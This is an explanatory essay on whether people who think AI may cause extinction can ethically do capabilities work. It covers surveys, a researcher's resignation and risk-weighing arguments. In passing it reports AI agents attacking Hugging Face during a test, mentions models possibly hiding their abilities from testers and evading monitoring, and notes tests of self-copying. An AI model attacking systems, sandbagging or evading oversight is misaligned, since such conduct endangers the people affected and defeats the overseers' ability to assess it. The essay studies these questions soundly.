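# The case against working on AI capabilities: the ethics of contributing and the reputation of the field

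## What is AI capabilities work, and what is the case against doing it?

AI capabilities work is research, engineering or product work whose main effect is that AI systems can do more or are more widely used. Several of the companies that do the most of this work also say the technology could end in disaster. According to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, OpenAI and Anthropic, and to some extent Google DeepMind, have expressed concern about catastrophic and even existential risks from AI. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.) Critics argue that people who believe this should not be building the technology. Some add that by building it, they discredit AI research and the people who warn about AI. Many people in this debate agree that the danger is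 real but disagree about which jobs someone who recognizes it can ethically take.

### The jobs in question

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose models. In its August 2024 update, 80,000 Hours listed four (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic) and named Mistral and xAI as contenders. The case against capabilities work applies much more strongly to some jobs at these companies than to others, so it helps to know what a few of those jobs involve.

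Pretraining is the first large stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pre-training* lists sample projects that include comparing how efficiently different versions of the Transformer (the design behind most language models) use computing power, and running one training job across thousands of chips. Few people would dispute that this is capabilities work, since if it succeeds, the company gets a more capable model for the same money.

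Applied capabilities work turns models into products, automation or agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Anthropic's *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator* describes an engineer who builds practice environments where Claude, the company's model, learns office work by trial and reward, including navigating an organisation's documents and making financial models. The engineer also works with product teams so that the training fits the features they ship. This work changes the model as well as packaging it, so the line between applied and basic work is not sharp.

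80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of expert opinions, uses "advancing capabilities" to mean making AI systems better at particular skills. That definition excludes the work of a salesperson. A broader definition could also include work that gets AI more widely used, such as sales, because good products attract investment that pays for the next, larger model.

Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, whether or not it also makes them more useful. Alignment is the part that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Interpretability researchers, for instance, study what goes on inside a trained model. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Interpretability* describes the work as a kind of reverse engineering. The researcher looks for the internal features that correspond to particular concepts and traces how the model combines them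 when it plans or reasons. Evaluators measure what a model can do. At the nonprofit METR, they design tasks that can show whether a model is dangerous, have people attempt them for comparison, and then run current models on them. An older METR advertisement gave the purpose as early warning, before AI agents could dramatically improve themselves. METR's *Careers* page also lists research on whether AI systems can evade monitoring.

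Some jobs are both capabilities work and safety research. After pretraining, engineers train a model further before customers use it, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* gives the purpose of this stage as improving the models' "capabilities, alignment, and safety". One method is RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A model that does what its user asks is better aligned, and it also sells better. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Reward Models Training* describes a similar job. A reward model stands in for the human judges during training, and the engineer who builds it works closely with alignment researchers while also making the training faster and larger. The categories overlap partly because capabilities work is defined by its main effect and safety research by its aim.

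### The argument in premises

The case against capabilities work comes down to four premises.

1. Capabilities work makes powerful AI arrive sooner.
2. Powerful AI may do grave harm, up to human extinction, and an earlier arrival leaves less time to prevent it.
3. The person doing the work accepts that this danger is real.
4. Nobody should knowingly add to such a danger without sufficient justification.

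It follows that a person who accepts the danger should not do capabilities work unless they have such a justification.

*Debate: Is it ethical to work at AI capabilities companies?* uses a shorter version of the argument. Its two debaters, Ben and Lawrence, drew their sides at random and warned readers that they did not necessarily hold the views they defended. Ben, who had to defend the jobs, summarised the opposing argument roughly as follows: causing an existential failure is bad, these companies have a direct way of causing one, and so people should not work for them. That version condemns every employee. Adding the worker's own belief makes the argument narrower and harder to dismiss. It would still apply to an engineer who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, but not to Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when 80,000 Hours wrote its guide and a prominent sceptic of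 AI safety. If LeCun is wrong about the risk, he is mistaken about the facts and is not knowingly gambling with anyone's life.

80,000 Hours accepts the empirical claim about timing for the overwhelming majority of roles at frontier companies, including those in marketing, fundraising and human resources, and calls the simple argument that results "very powerful". It thinks some roles matter more than others. Training larger models on more data and computing power probably speeds up AI progress most, better algorithms and better data are also important, and fine-tuning and building applications do less. One person's share is also small, although the possible harm is very large. An expert whom 80,000 Hours quotes pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add a six-thousandth.

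It is less obvious that developing advanced AI sooner makes it more dangerous. If researchers slow down while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, they can use all that hardware at once when they start again. Progress in the last stretch, when society most needs time to adapt, could then be faster than without the slowdown. People in the field call this a hardware overhang. 80,000 Hours treats it as a real possibility, but still thinks it a reasonable rule of thumb to avoid work whose primary effect is to speed up progress towards AI that would transform society.

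The words "without sufficient justification" turn a prohibition into a burden of proof. Ben thought that a worker with a concrete plan for averting the catastrophe could meet it even if the plan had only a 10% chance of success. Lawrence agreed that such cases could exist, but guessed that of the thousands of people who had joined a company citing safety, fewer than ten had ever been in any of the situations Ben described. Neither had a count, but if Lawrence is even roughly right, the exception covers very few of the people who claim it.

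Critics also differ over how many jobs the conclusion rules out. The rule of thumb from 80,000 Hours allows safety, security and some governance roles inside the companies, and its guide recommends several of them. *Several promising software engineers have asked me: Should I work at a frontier AI lab?* says the answer is always no. It argues that most safety work at the companies "enables or excuses continued scaling" without solving the hard problems of alignment, so safety researchers there also help to bring the danger closer. The essay recommends policy work or jobs at outside groups such as METR instead. This stronger conclusion needs an extra premise, that safety research inside a company does more to speed AI up than to make it safe. A reader can accept all four premises above and still reject that one.

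Defenders have five main replies. First, powerful AI could relieve so much disease and poverty that delaying it would do great harm. Second, if one person refuses the job, someone else will take it. Third, cautious people inside a company can influence its decisions or warn others when something goes wrong. Fourth, good safety research needs access to the most capable models, and the frontier companies control that access. Fifth, AI systems are already injuring people, and dealing with those harms matters more than whether a job counts as capabilities or safety. In the second reply, defenders dispute that the individual worker speeds anything up, while in the other four they mostly accept the speed-up and try to justify it.

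### The claim about reputation

The four premises do not entail the separate charge that capabilities work discredits the field, because work can be wrong without harming anyone's reputation. Justified work can also look terrible from outside.

"The field" also has two meanings. One is the AI safety field, made up of the researchers, organisations and funders who work on reducing risks from advanced AI. The worry then is that outsiders will see these people take jobs building AI and conclude that they do not believe their own warnings. One expert consulted by 80,000 Hours made a related point. If all the conscientious people refused to work on capabilities until alignment was in better shape, their refusal would influence the culture of AI research, and those who take the jobs anyway weaken that influence.

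"The field" can also mean AI research as a whole, and the fear is then that the public will come to see it much as many people see fossil fuel companies. Safety research and AI research won't necessarily lose the public's trust together. For example, someone who decides that the warnings about AI were never sincere may trust safety researchers less and AI products more. AI companies may also benefit from their association with safety research. A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* asked whether 80,000 Hours, an organisation known for wanting people to do good, gives the companies a "Halo Effect" by recommending that people work there.

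### How the dispute arose

Safety researchers have worked inside AI companies since the 2010s, and often the same people did both safety and capabilities work. Anthropic's job advertisements list its team's earlier projects, including both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda from 2016, and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. According to 80,000 Hours, seven OpenAI employees left in 2021 to start Anthropic, partly over differences about safety. Anthropic then became a frontier AI company as well.

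For its *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered especially well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and they disagreed widely. One wrote that nobody had a plan for stopping AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across most intellectual work) from destroying the world, and that publishing capabilities advances was therefore unacceptable. Another thought that the skills a junior employee gained would probably do more good than their contribution to capabilities would do harm. 80,000 Hours drew on these answers for its June 2023 guide, which begins its recommendation with "it's complicated".

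The same year, Nate Soares publicly asked people to stop advancing capabilities. He was leading the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies alignment. The argument reached the general public in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning on X. The warning drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026).

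### Soares's request, and the borderline jobs

In a short post, *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, Soares (2023) called pushing the frontier within the current approach to AI "highly anti-social" and asked those doing it "directly and purposefully for its own sake" to stop. He had drafted the post before two better-known appeals that spring, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a pause and an article in *TIME*, and he published it unedited except for an added note.

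Soares thinks that humanity must build AGI eventually, so he does not oppose capabilities work permanently, but he expects AGI to kill everyone if people build it before they understand what they are doing. He suggested that, in the meantime, researchers try to find out why modern AI systems work as well as they do, preferably with colleagues at other organisations who promise not to use their insights to advance the frontier until they have that understanding.

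Readers pressed Soares on the exemption for alignment research. One described a plan that would use up some of the remaining time if it failed, but if it succeeded would get a tenth of the way to aligned AGI, with an additional 20% chance of giving regulators evidence that moved them to act. The reader's real example was ARC Evals, the group that became METR. Its tests of GPT-4 may have helped to inspire AutoGPT, an early program for running a language model as an agent, which the reader estimated had shortened the remaining time by a few weeks at most. Soares answered that his request did not cover such work, though he would not make all the same trade-offs himself. He was addressing people who push the frontier on purpose, not alignment researchers who do so as a side effect they regret.

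Another reader asked what the point was, since anyone who read the post would claim the exemption. Someone replied that many people don't claim it, because they think faster AI is good. Both points seem right. Soares conceded that some people who just want to do capabilities research will talk themselves into calling it alignment. Those people will pass a test of motive that workers apply to themselves.

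The most practical questions came from a job-hunter who could not find a safety job and wanted to know which jobs the request covered. It clearly ruled out working on GPT-5 as a research scientist at OpenAI. The job-hunter asked whether it also ruled out building user interfaces at OpenAI, or infrastructure at Cohere, a strong company behind the leaders. Other examples were working at a hedge fund that invests in AI, at a firm that pays OpenAI to build products on its models, or at Google in a job that has nothing to do with AI.

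One commenter answered that using existing AI to make products is fine, because advancing the frontier is the dangerous part, but that nobody should do interface or infrastructure work for a company that is advancing capabilities. This rules out the OpenAI job and allows the one at the product firm. Whether it allows the Cohere job depends on whether a company behind the leaders counts as advancing capabilities. The rule is easy to apply, but it leaves out the money that the product firm sends to OpenAI. 80,000 Hours also suggests AI product companies as an alternative to the frontier, though it acknowledges that good products increase the investment that drives faster progress. It does not object to ordinary software engineering at a large technology firm, which would cover the Google job. The hedge fund job got no answer. Judged by its main effect, it would depend on whether the fund puts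 new money into AI companies or only trades shares that other investors already hold.

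## Do the people building frontier AI believe it is dangerous?

The case against capabilities work applies to people who accept that the danger is real, so it matters how many of the people building AI accept this. On 8 September 2026 one of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people across the industry believed their work could kill everyone. Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with him. Other evidence comes from warnings signed by company heads and from surveys of AI researchers.

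### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain who had studied mathematics, spent three years on pretraining research, which is capabilities work, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation in a series of posts on X and said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reproduced much of a warning written by someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..." and denied that this was a marketing stunt. He wrote that executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he heard the same people express fear in private. He thought neither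 company was acting responsibly. In his view, many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but were racing to be first.

Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish newspaper article, includes the parts of the thread where Coxon set out what he wanted. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Coxon was optimistic about coordination and thought such warning shots had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a pace of development. But he did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race. He thought preventing one might take costly measures, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

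Coxon also asked researchers still at the companies whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system, one far beyond human abilities, without rigorously understanding its mind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, read this as a call for other employees to follow his lead, but the words she quoted are milder. He asked whether researchers should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions, which they could do without resigning.

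Coxon found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. He had joined the company from OpenAI earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. But he had come to think that no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He said things could already be out of control by the end of 2027. In the interview behind Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later.

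He told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months. Employees get to keep their stock only after six months, so he left without any Anthropic stock. He still owned equity in OpenAI.

### What his colleagues said

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted his estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that Hubinger considered the risk from present models low and was worried about their successors. Many accounts left out this caveat.

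Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. In general, he added, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Nolan, he also wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour.

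Marks wrote that he was not posting on behalf of Anthropic, and Hubinger presented his 10% as his personal view. Neither gave a count of how many colleagues agreed. Both also work on safety, which attracts people who are already worried. Marks's remark about seniority could mean that people grow more concerned as they learn more, or that Anthropic's senior staff tend to be those who joined early, when the company was a small group that had left OpenAI partly over safety. Coxon's account is useful here because he worked on capabilities at both companies.

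People elsewhere made similar statements. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

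### What company heads have signed and said

Company leaders had publicly acknowledged the danger three years earlier, in mid-2023, by signing a short statement that called for making the "risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* include OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. Their signatures show that they had heard of the danger and didn't think it absurd. But the statement contains no probability, and someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it in good conscience. The signatories also didn't promise to build anything more slowly.

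Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Logan Bartlett in a 2023 interview that he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%. His estimate included both danger from the models themselves and misuse by people, organisations or countries. Such a catastrophe need not mean extinction, so people who quote the figure as his probability that AI kills everyone overstate what he said. But he believed the risk of disaster was large while running a company that trains frontier models, which is enough for the third premise.

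In July 2026 more than 1,250 people, many of them staff at frontier companies, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that the world lacked the tools to slow frontier AI deliberately and might need them. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* quotes one signatory, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, as warning of "unprecedented social and safety risks" if nobody manages the trend. The letter shows widespread concern about pace, but a person could sign it out of worry about cyberattacks or lost jobs and give extinction little thought.

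### Surveys of AI researchers

Statements like these come from people who chose to speak. AI Impacts, a research group, tries to also reach those who haven't by writing to every author it can find from leading publication venues. It has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 and published its latest round in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, describes the method and the main results.

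AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five large AI conferences or in a leading machine-learning journal. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

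These researchers answered in December 2024, so their answers were more than 18 months old on publication and came well before the incidents of summer 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. The median on the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median was also 5% in 2022, from a much smaller sample. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the median doubled while the mean rose by only about two points. More researchers near the middle had come to see the risk as substantial, but the mean was already high because of the most worried researchers.

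Nine in ten invited researchers did not respond, and those who were worried may have been more likely to answer. The survey's lead author argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this cannot explain the headline figure. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to respond. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few quit when extinction came up. She also looked at researchers who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as everyone else's. This is a good check against the suspicion that campaigners filled in the forms, but it concerns the 2023 round, when 15% of those invited took part.

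Researchers appear less alarmed when asked a different question. O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to describe their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. The survey's response rate was 4%. Both results can be right, since a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more from day to day about fraud or surveillance.

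The larger problem with using the AI Impacts survey to learn what builders believe is who gets invited. Frontier companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran it think it probably under-represents those companies' staff. If Marks is right about senior colleagues, the people closest to frontier models may be more worried than the average author, but the survey cannot confirm that.

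### Sincere fear or marketing

Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor companies already in the lead. The timing gives these critics some reason for suspicion, since Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing a listing too.

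Most of the available evidence fits the view that the warnings are sincere better than the view that they are mainly marketing. If they are sincere, staff should sound at least as alarmed in private as in public, and some people should keep warning when they have nothing to sell, or even when speaking harms them. Coxon said that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Hubinger still worked for the company when he told the public that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence, a statement unlikely to reassure investors. Axios' reporters talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened.

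The private statements would be the best evidence if outsiders could check them. Coxon did not name any executives or recount specific conversations, and Axios did not name its sources. Its journalists acknowledged that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". Hubinger, Marks and Turner agreed with Coxon, which makes his description of his colleagues more credible, but they all belonged to the same professional circle.

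Coxon's forfeited equity is strong evidence that he was sincere. He gave up a stake in one of the most valuable private companies in the world when he could have waited eight weeks, and he attacked OpenAI, whose equity he still held, as harshly as Anthropic. It is hard to see a financial motive. But we can't infer from this what the colleagues who stayed believe, and a sincere person can be wrong about the danger.

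Both explanations can be true. A company gains from describing its product as immensely powerful even when the people describing it are frightened. That gain matters less to the ethical argument than it appears, because the third premise concerns what an individual worker believes, regardless of how the company markets its product. That premise would not apply to an executive who warned of extinction without believing it, but the executive would have misled the public.

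### Builders who reject the risk

Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" is too broad. By his own account, many at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and sceptics such as LeCun did not share the fear. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a probability of 1% or less.

A researcher who sincerely puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 1% accepts the third premise, because that risk is enormous by the standards of any other industry. The argument from acknowledged risk does not apply to researchers who think the chance is practically zero. Critics would first have to persuade them that the danger is real, or else argue that they were careless in dismissing it. The charge of carelessness needs a premise about how carefully people must consider a question before acting on their answer.

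Researchers who believe AI is dangerous may still want it developed faster. AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose faster than the current pace, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. About half of the sample put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, so some of those who want to go faster probably think the risk is substantial. They might dispute that AI arriving earlier makes things worse.

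### What a personal probability can show

Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction the way they can check a weather forecast. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, we can count whether it rained on about ten of them. Human extinction has no past cases to count, and if it happened nobody would be left to score the forecast. An estimate of it reflects how strongly someone believes it will happen. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed not unreasonable, and he has also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

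Small changes in wording can greatly change experts' answers. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the survey asked when machines could automate every occupation, the date was 2098. The survey's authors do not know why the answers differ by 56 years. Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of a talk at Harvard answered an adapted version of the extinction question. Before the talk, the median answer was between 40 and 60%, presumably in part because worried people had chosen to come.

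The 10% figure also appears so often that it can seem better established than it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the same question the researchers were asked. The median was 10.0%, and nine in ten answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models were probably echoing their training data, which includes published polls. People read those polls too, so the agreement between Hinton, Hubinger and the median researcher is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be.

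Similar numbers can also refer to very different outcomes:

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade |
| Irving | about 50% | human extinction | none stated |
| Amodei | 10–25% | catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | none stated |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | median 10%, mean 18.3% | extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | no limit |

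Nolan described Hubinger's figure as close to the 10% that researchers gave in 2022 when AI Impacts asked about losing control of advanced AI. But those respondents could count outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered, while Hubinger meant everyone's death within ten years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, set a far lower bar for catastrophe, under which a financial loss of $100 billion was enough. Its experts judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual.

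AI Impacts defends asking for such guesses because they disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, but it recommends treating them as rough estimates. For the case against capabilities work, they are much better evidence that many researchers think AI is dangerous than of how dangerous it is.

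## Is it wrong to impose a risk you believe is real?

Many people who build AI believe it might kill everyone, so those who speed it up are risking other people's lives as well as their own. According to the fourth premise of the case against capabilities work, they need a sufficient justification. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues that the leading companies do not have one.

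### The taxi driver and the company head

Häggström asks the reader to imagine sitting in the back of a taxi with two close family members. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Any sensible passenger would refuse, because a successful jump would save five minutes but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

He compares this driver with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether OpenAI should release GPT-5. Both men hope to do something useful, and in both cases the possible loss is far larger than the intended gain. Häggström sees three differences, all of which he thinks give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. First, the passenger knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate for an AI release. Second, the stakes are higher with AI, since a new model could do far more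 good than saving five minutes, and a rogue one could kill eight billion people instead of four. Third, the driver asks permission, while Altman had asked few or none of the people he might be endangering.

Only the third clearly does. An unknown probability could be lower than 1%, so it counts against the release only if the burden of proof falls on whoever creates the risk. Higher stakes favour restraint only if the possible harm has grown more than the possible benefit. The example also makes refusal easy, because five minutes is worth so little. If a passenger were having a heart attack and five minutes might save her, jumping could be reasonable.

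Häggström draws a comparison with Trinity, the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had wondered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it could not. Three of them studied the question more closely and reported that ignition seemed very unlikely, but that further work was "highly desirable". Häggström finds a similar passage in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and released it while saying that these risks needed more research.

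The physicists' report is dated 1946, so it is weak evidence of what the people in charge had read before the Trinity test in 1945. Physics could also answer the question of whether the test would ignite the atmosphere, and we now know that it could not have. Nobody can do a similar calculation for an advanced AI model. But in both cases a small group went ahead on everyone's behalf while experts still had doubts. Humanity's survival after Trinity, GPT-4 and GPT-5 does not show that those decisions were right, because imposing a risk can be wrong even if no harm follows.

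### How much risk is too much

Häggström accepts very small risks of catastrophe, and would not object to a model with a 10⁻³⁰ probability of ending civilisation. People cross streets even though doing so could conceivably set off a chain of events that ends in global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War.

The acceptable limit must be somewhere above that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI. He puts his own at 2%, because other dangers threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Häggström does not give his own figure, but he believes the current risk is well into double digits and far above any limit he would accept.

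He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. But the risks may not be independent. If the danger comes from one or two large jumps in ability, most releases add little to it.

Häggström's conclusion depends mainly on the premises that the risk is large and that developers must show otherwise before they proceed. If the risk is above 10%, the exact limit hardly matters, since even Aaronson's rules out a risk that high. If it is one in a million, Häggström is not prepared to call the release wrong on that ground alone. The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Drug companies similarly have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it.

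Häggström argues that AI companies cannot meet it with their present tests. Testers cannot try every situation a model will face, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities from them. Testing also means running the model before anyone knows whether it is safe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which supports the last point.

His argument is about the companies and their leaders. An engineer who makes pretraining more efficient does not decide what to release. That probably reduces the engineer's share of the blame but does not remove it, because people can be responsible for contributing to a wrong without making the final decision.

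### An illustration: 8,000 lives and 12 hours

Suppose a company brings a powerful AI system forward and thereby raises the chance that everyone dies by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 deaths on average, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

If the technology would also prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million yearly deaths, it would save six million lives a year, or about 16,000 a day. Bringing it forward by about 12 hours would then save as many lives as would be lost to the added risk. The table shows how much earlier the technology would have to arrive to offset other levels of risk.

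| Added risk that everyone dies | Expected deaths | Break-even if AI prevents a tenth of deaths | Break-even if AI prevents all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 16 months | 7 weeks |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 13 years | 16 months |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 133 years | 13 years |

The risk to weigh is the risk that the speed-up adds, which may be much smaller than the total. An engineer who puts the total risk at 10% might think that having the technology arrive a month early adds only a hundredth of a percentage point. Nobody knows the true figure, or how many deaths the technology would prevent, so a person can reach either verdict by choosing both numbers. A tiny contribution doesn't make a bad trade acceptable, because an engineer who provides a thousandth of the speed-up brings roughly a thousandth of both the benefit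 and the risk.

Counting future generations greatly changes the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once estimated, on conservative assumptions, that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. With that many lives at stake, a one-in-a-million risk means an expected loss of ten billion lives, and the 12 hours in the first row becomes about 1,700 years. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future people but considers it an impractical detour, because the threat to people alive now is reason enough to act. He is also wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, and philosophers still disagree about whether that is a sound way to make decisions.

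Someone might also count the wellbeing of AI systems. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, warns that a utilitarian who does so could accept human extinction if enough happy AIs took our place. It claims that such views are common at AI companies, based partly on employees' ties to the effective altruism movement, but those ties are poor evidence of what risks they would accept. The essay also cites an estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, but this is a guess by one researcher, Andrew Critch.

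### Russian roulette or risky surgery

Critics often compare building AI to playing Russian roulette with humanity. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead compares it to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. On this view, a world without superintelligence is also deadly, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within roughly a century unless medicine changes radically.

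His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People alive today have about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, so most of the 97% comes from the assumption that ageing is curable.

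A more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. If the initial risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal choice under his formula is to launch immediately. If the initial risk is 50% and falls at the same rate, the optimal choice is to wait about nine years.

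These results depend on how many people die during the wait. In the basic model, one person in 40 dies each year, or about 200 million people worldwide. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, less than a third as many. With a death rate of 0.8% a year, which is close to the real one, the same formula gives a recommended wait of about four years in the 10% case. That delay is still short, but long enough to matter to someone deciding whether to speed up AI development this year.

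Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though he called any such estimate very speculative. He added that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more. If so, how much risk is accepted would depend on who makes the decision.

Bostrom's claim is narrower than the 97% might suggest. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations and does not recommend any policy. In the online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach, though it might be part of a better one. He sums up his practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning build the capability quickly, then perhaps pause briefly before full deployment, when safety research is most productive.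 This is a defence of capabilities work, but it depends on somebody being able to pause at the end. Bostrom says that competition limits a company's ability to pause alone, because any lead is only a few months.

### Who has agreed to the gamble?

A surgeon needs the patient's consent even when the odds are good. In an online argument about Anthropic, a defender of the company compared its work to a dangerous operation on a dying patient, and a critic replied that operating without consent would be wrong. Patients can also make different choices from one another. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch of superintelligence than the young and healthy, who have more time to wait. But a launch would expose everyone to the risk, whatever each person would have chosen.

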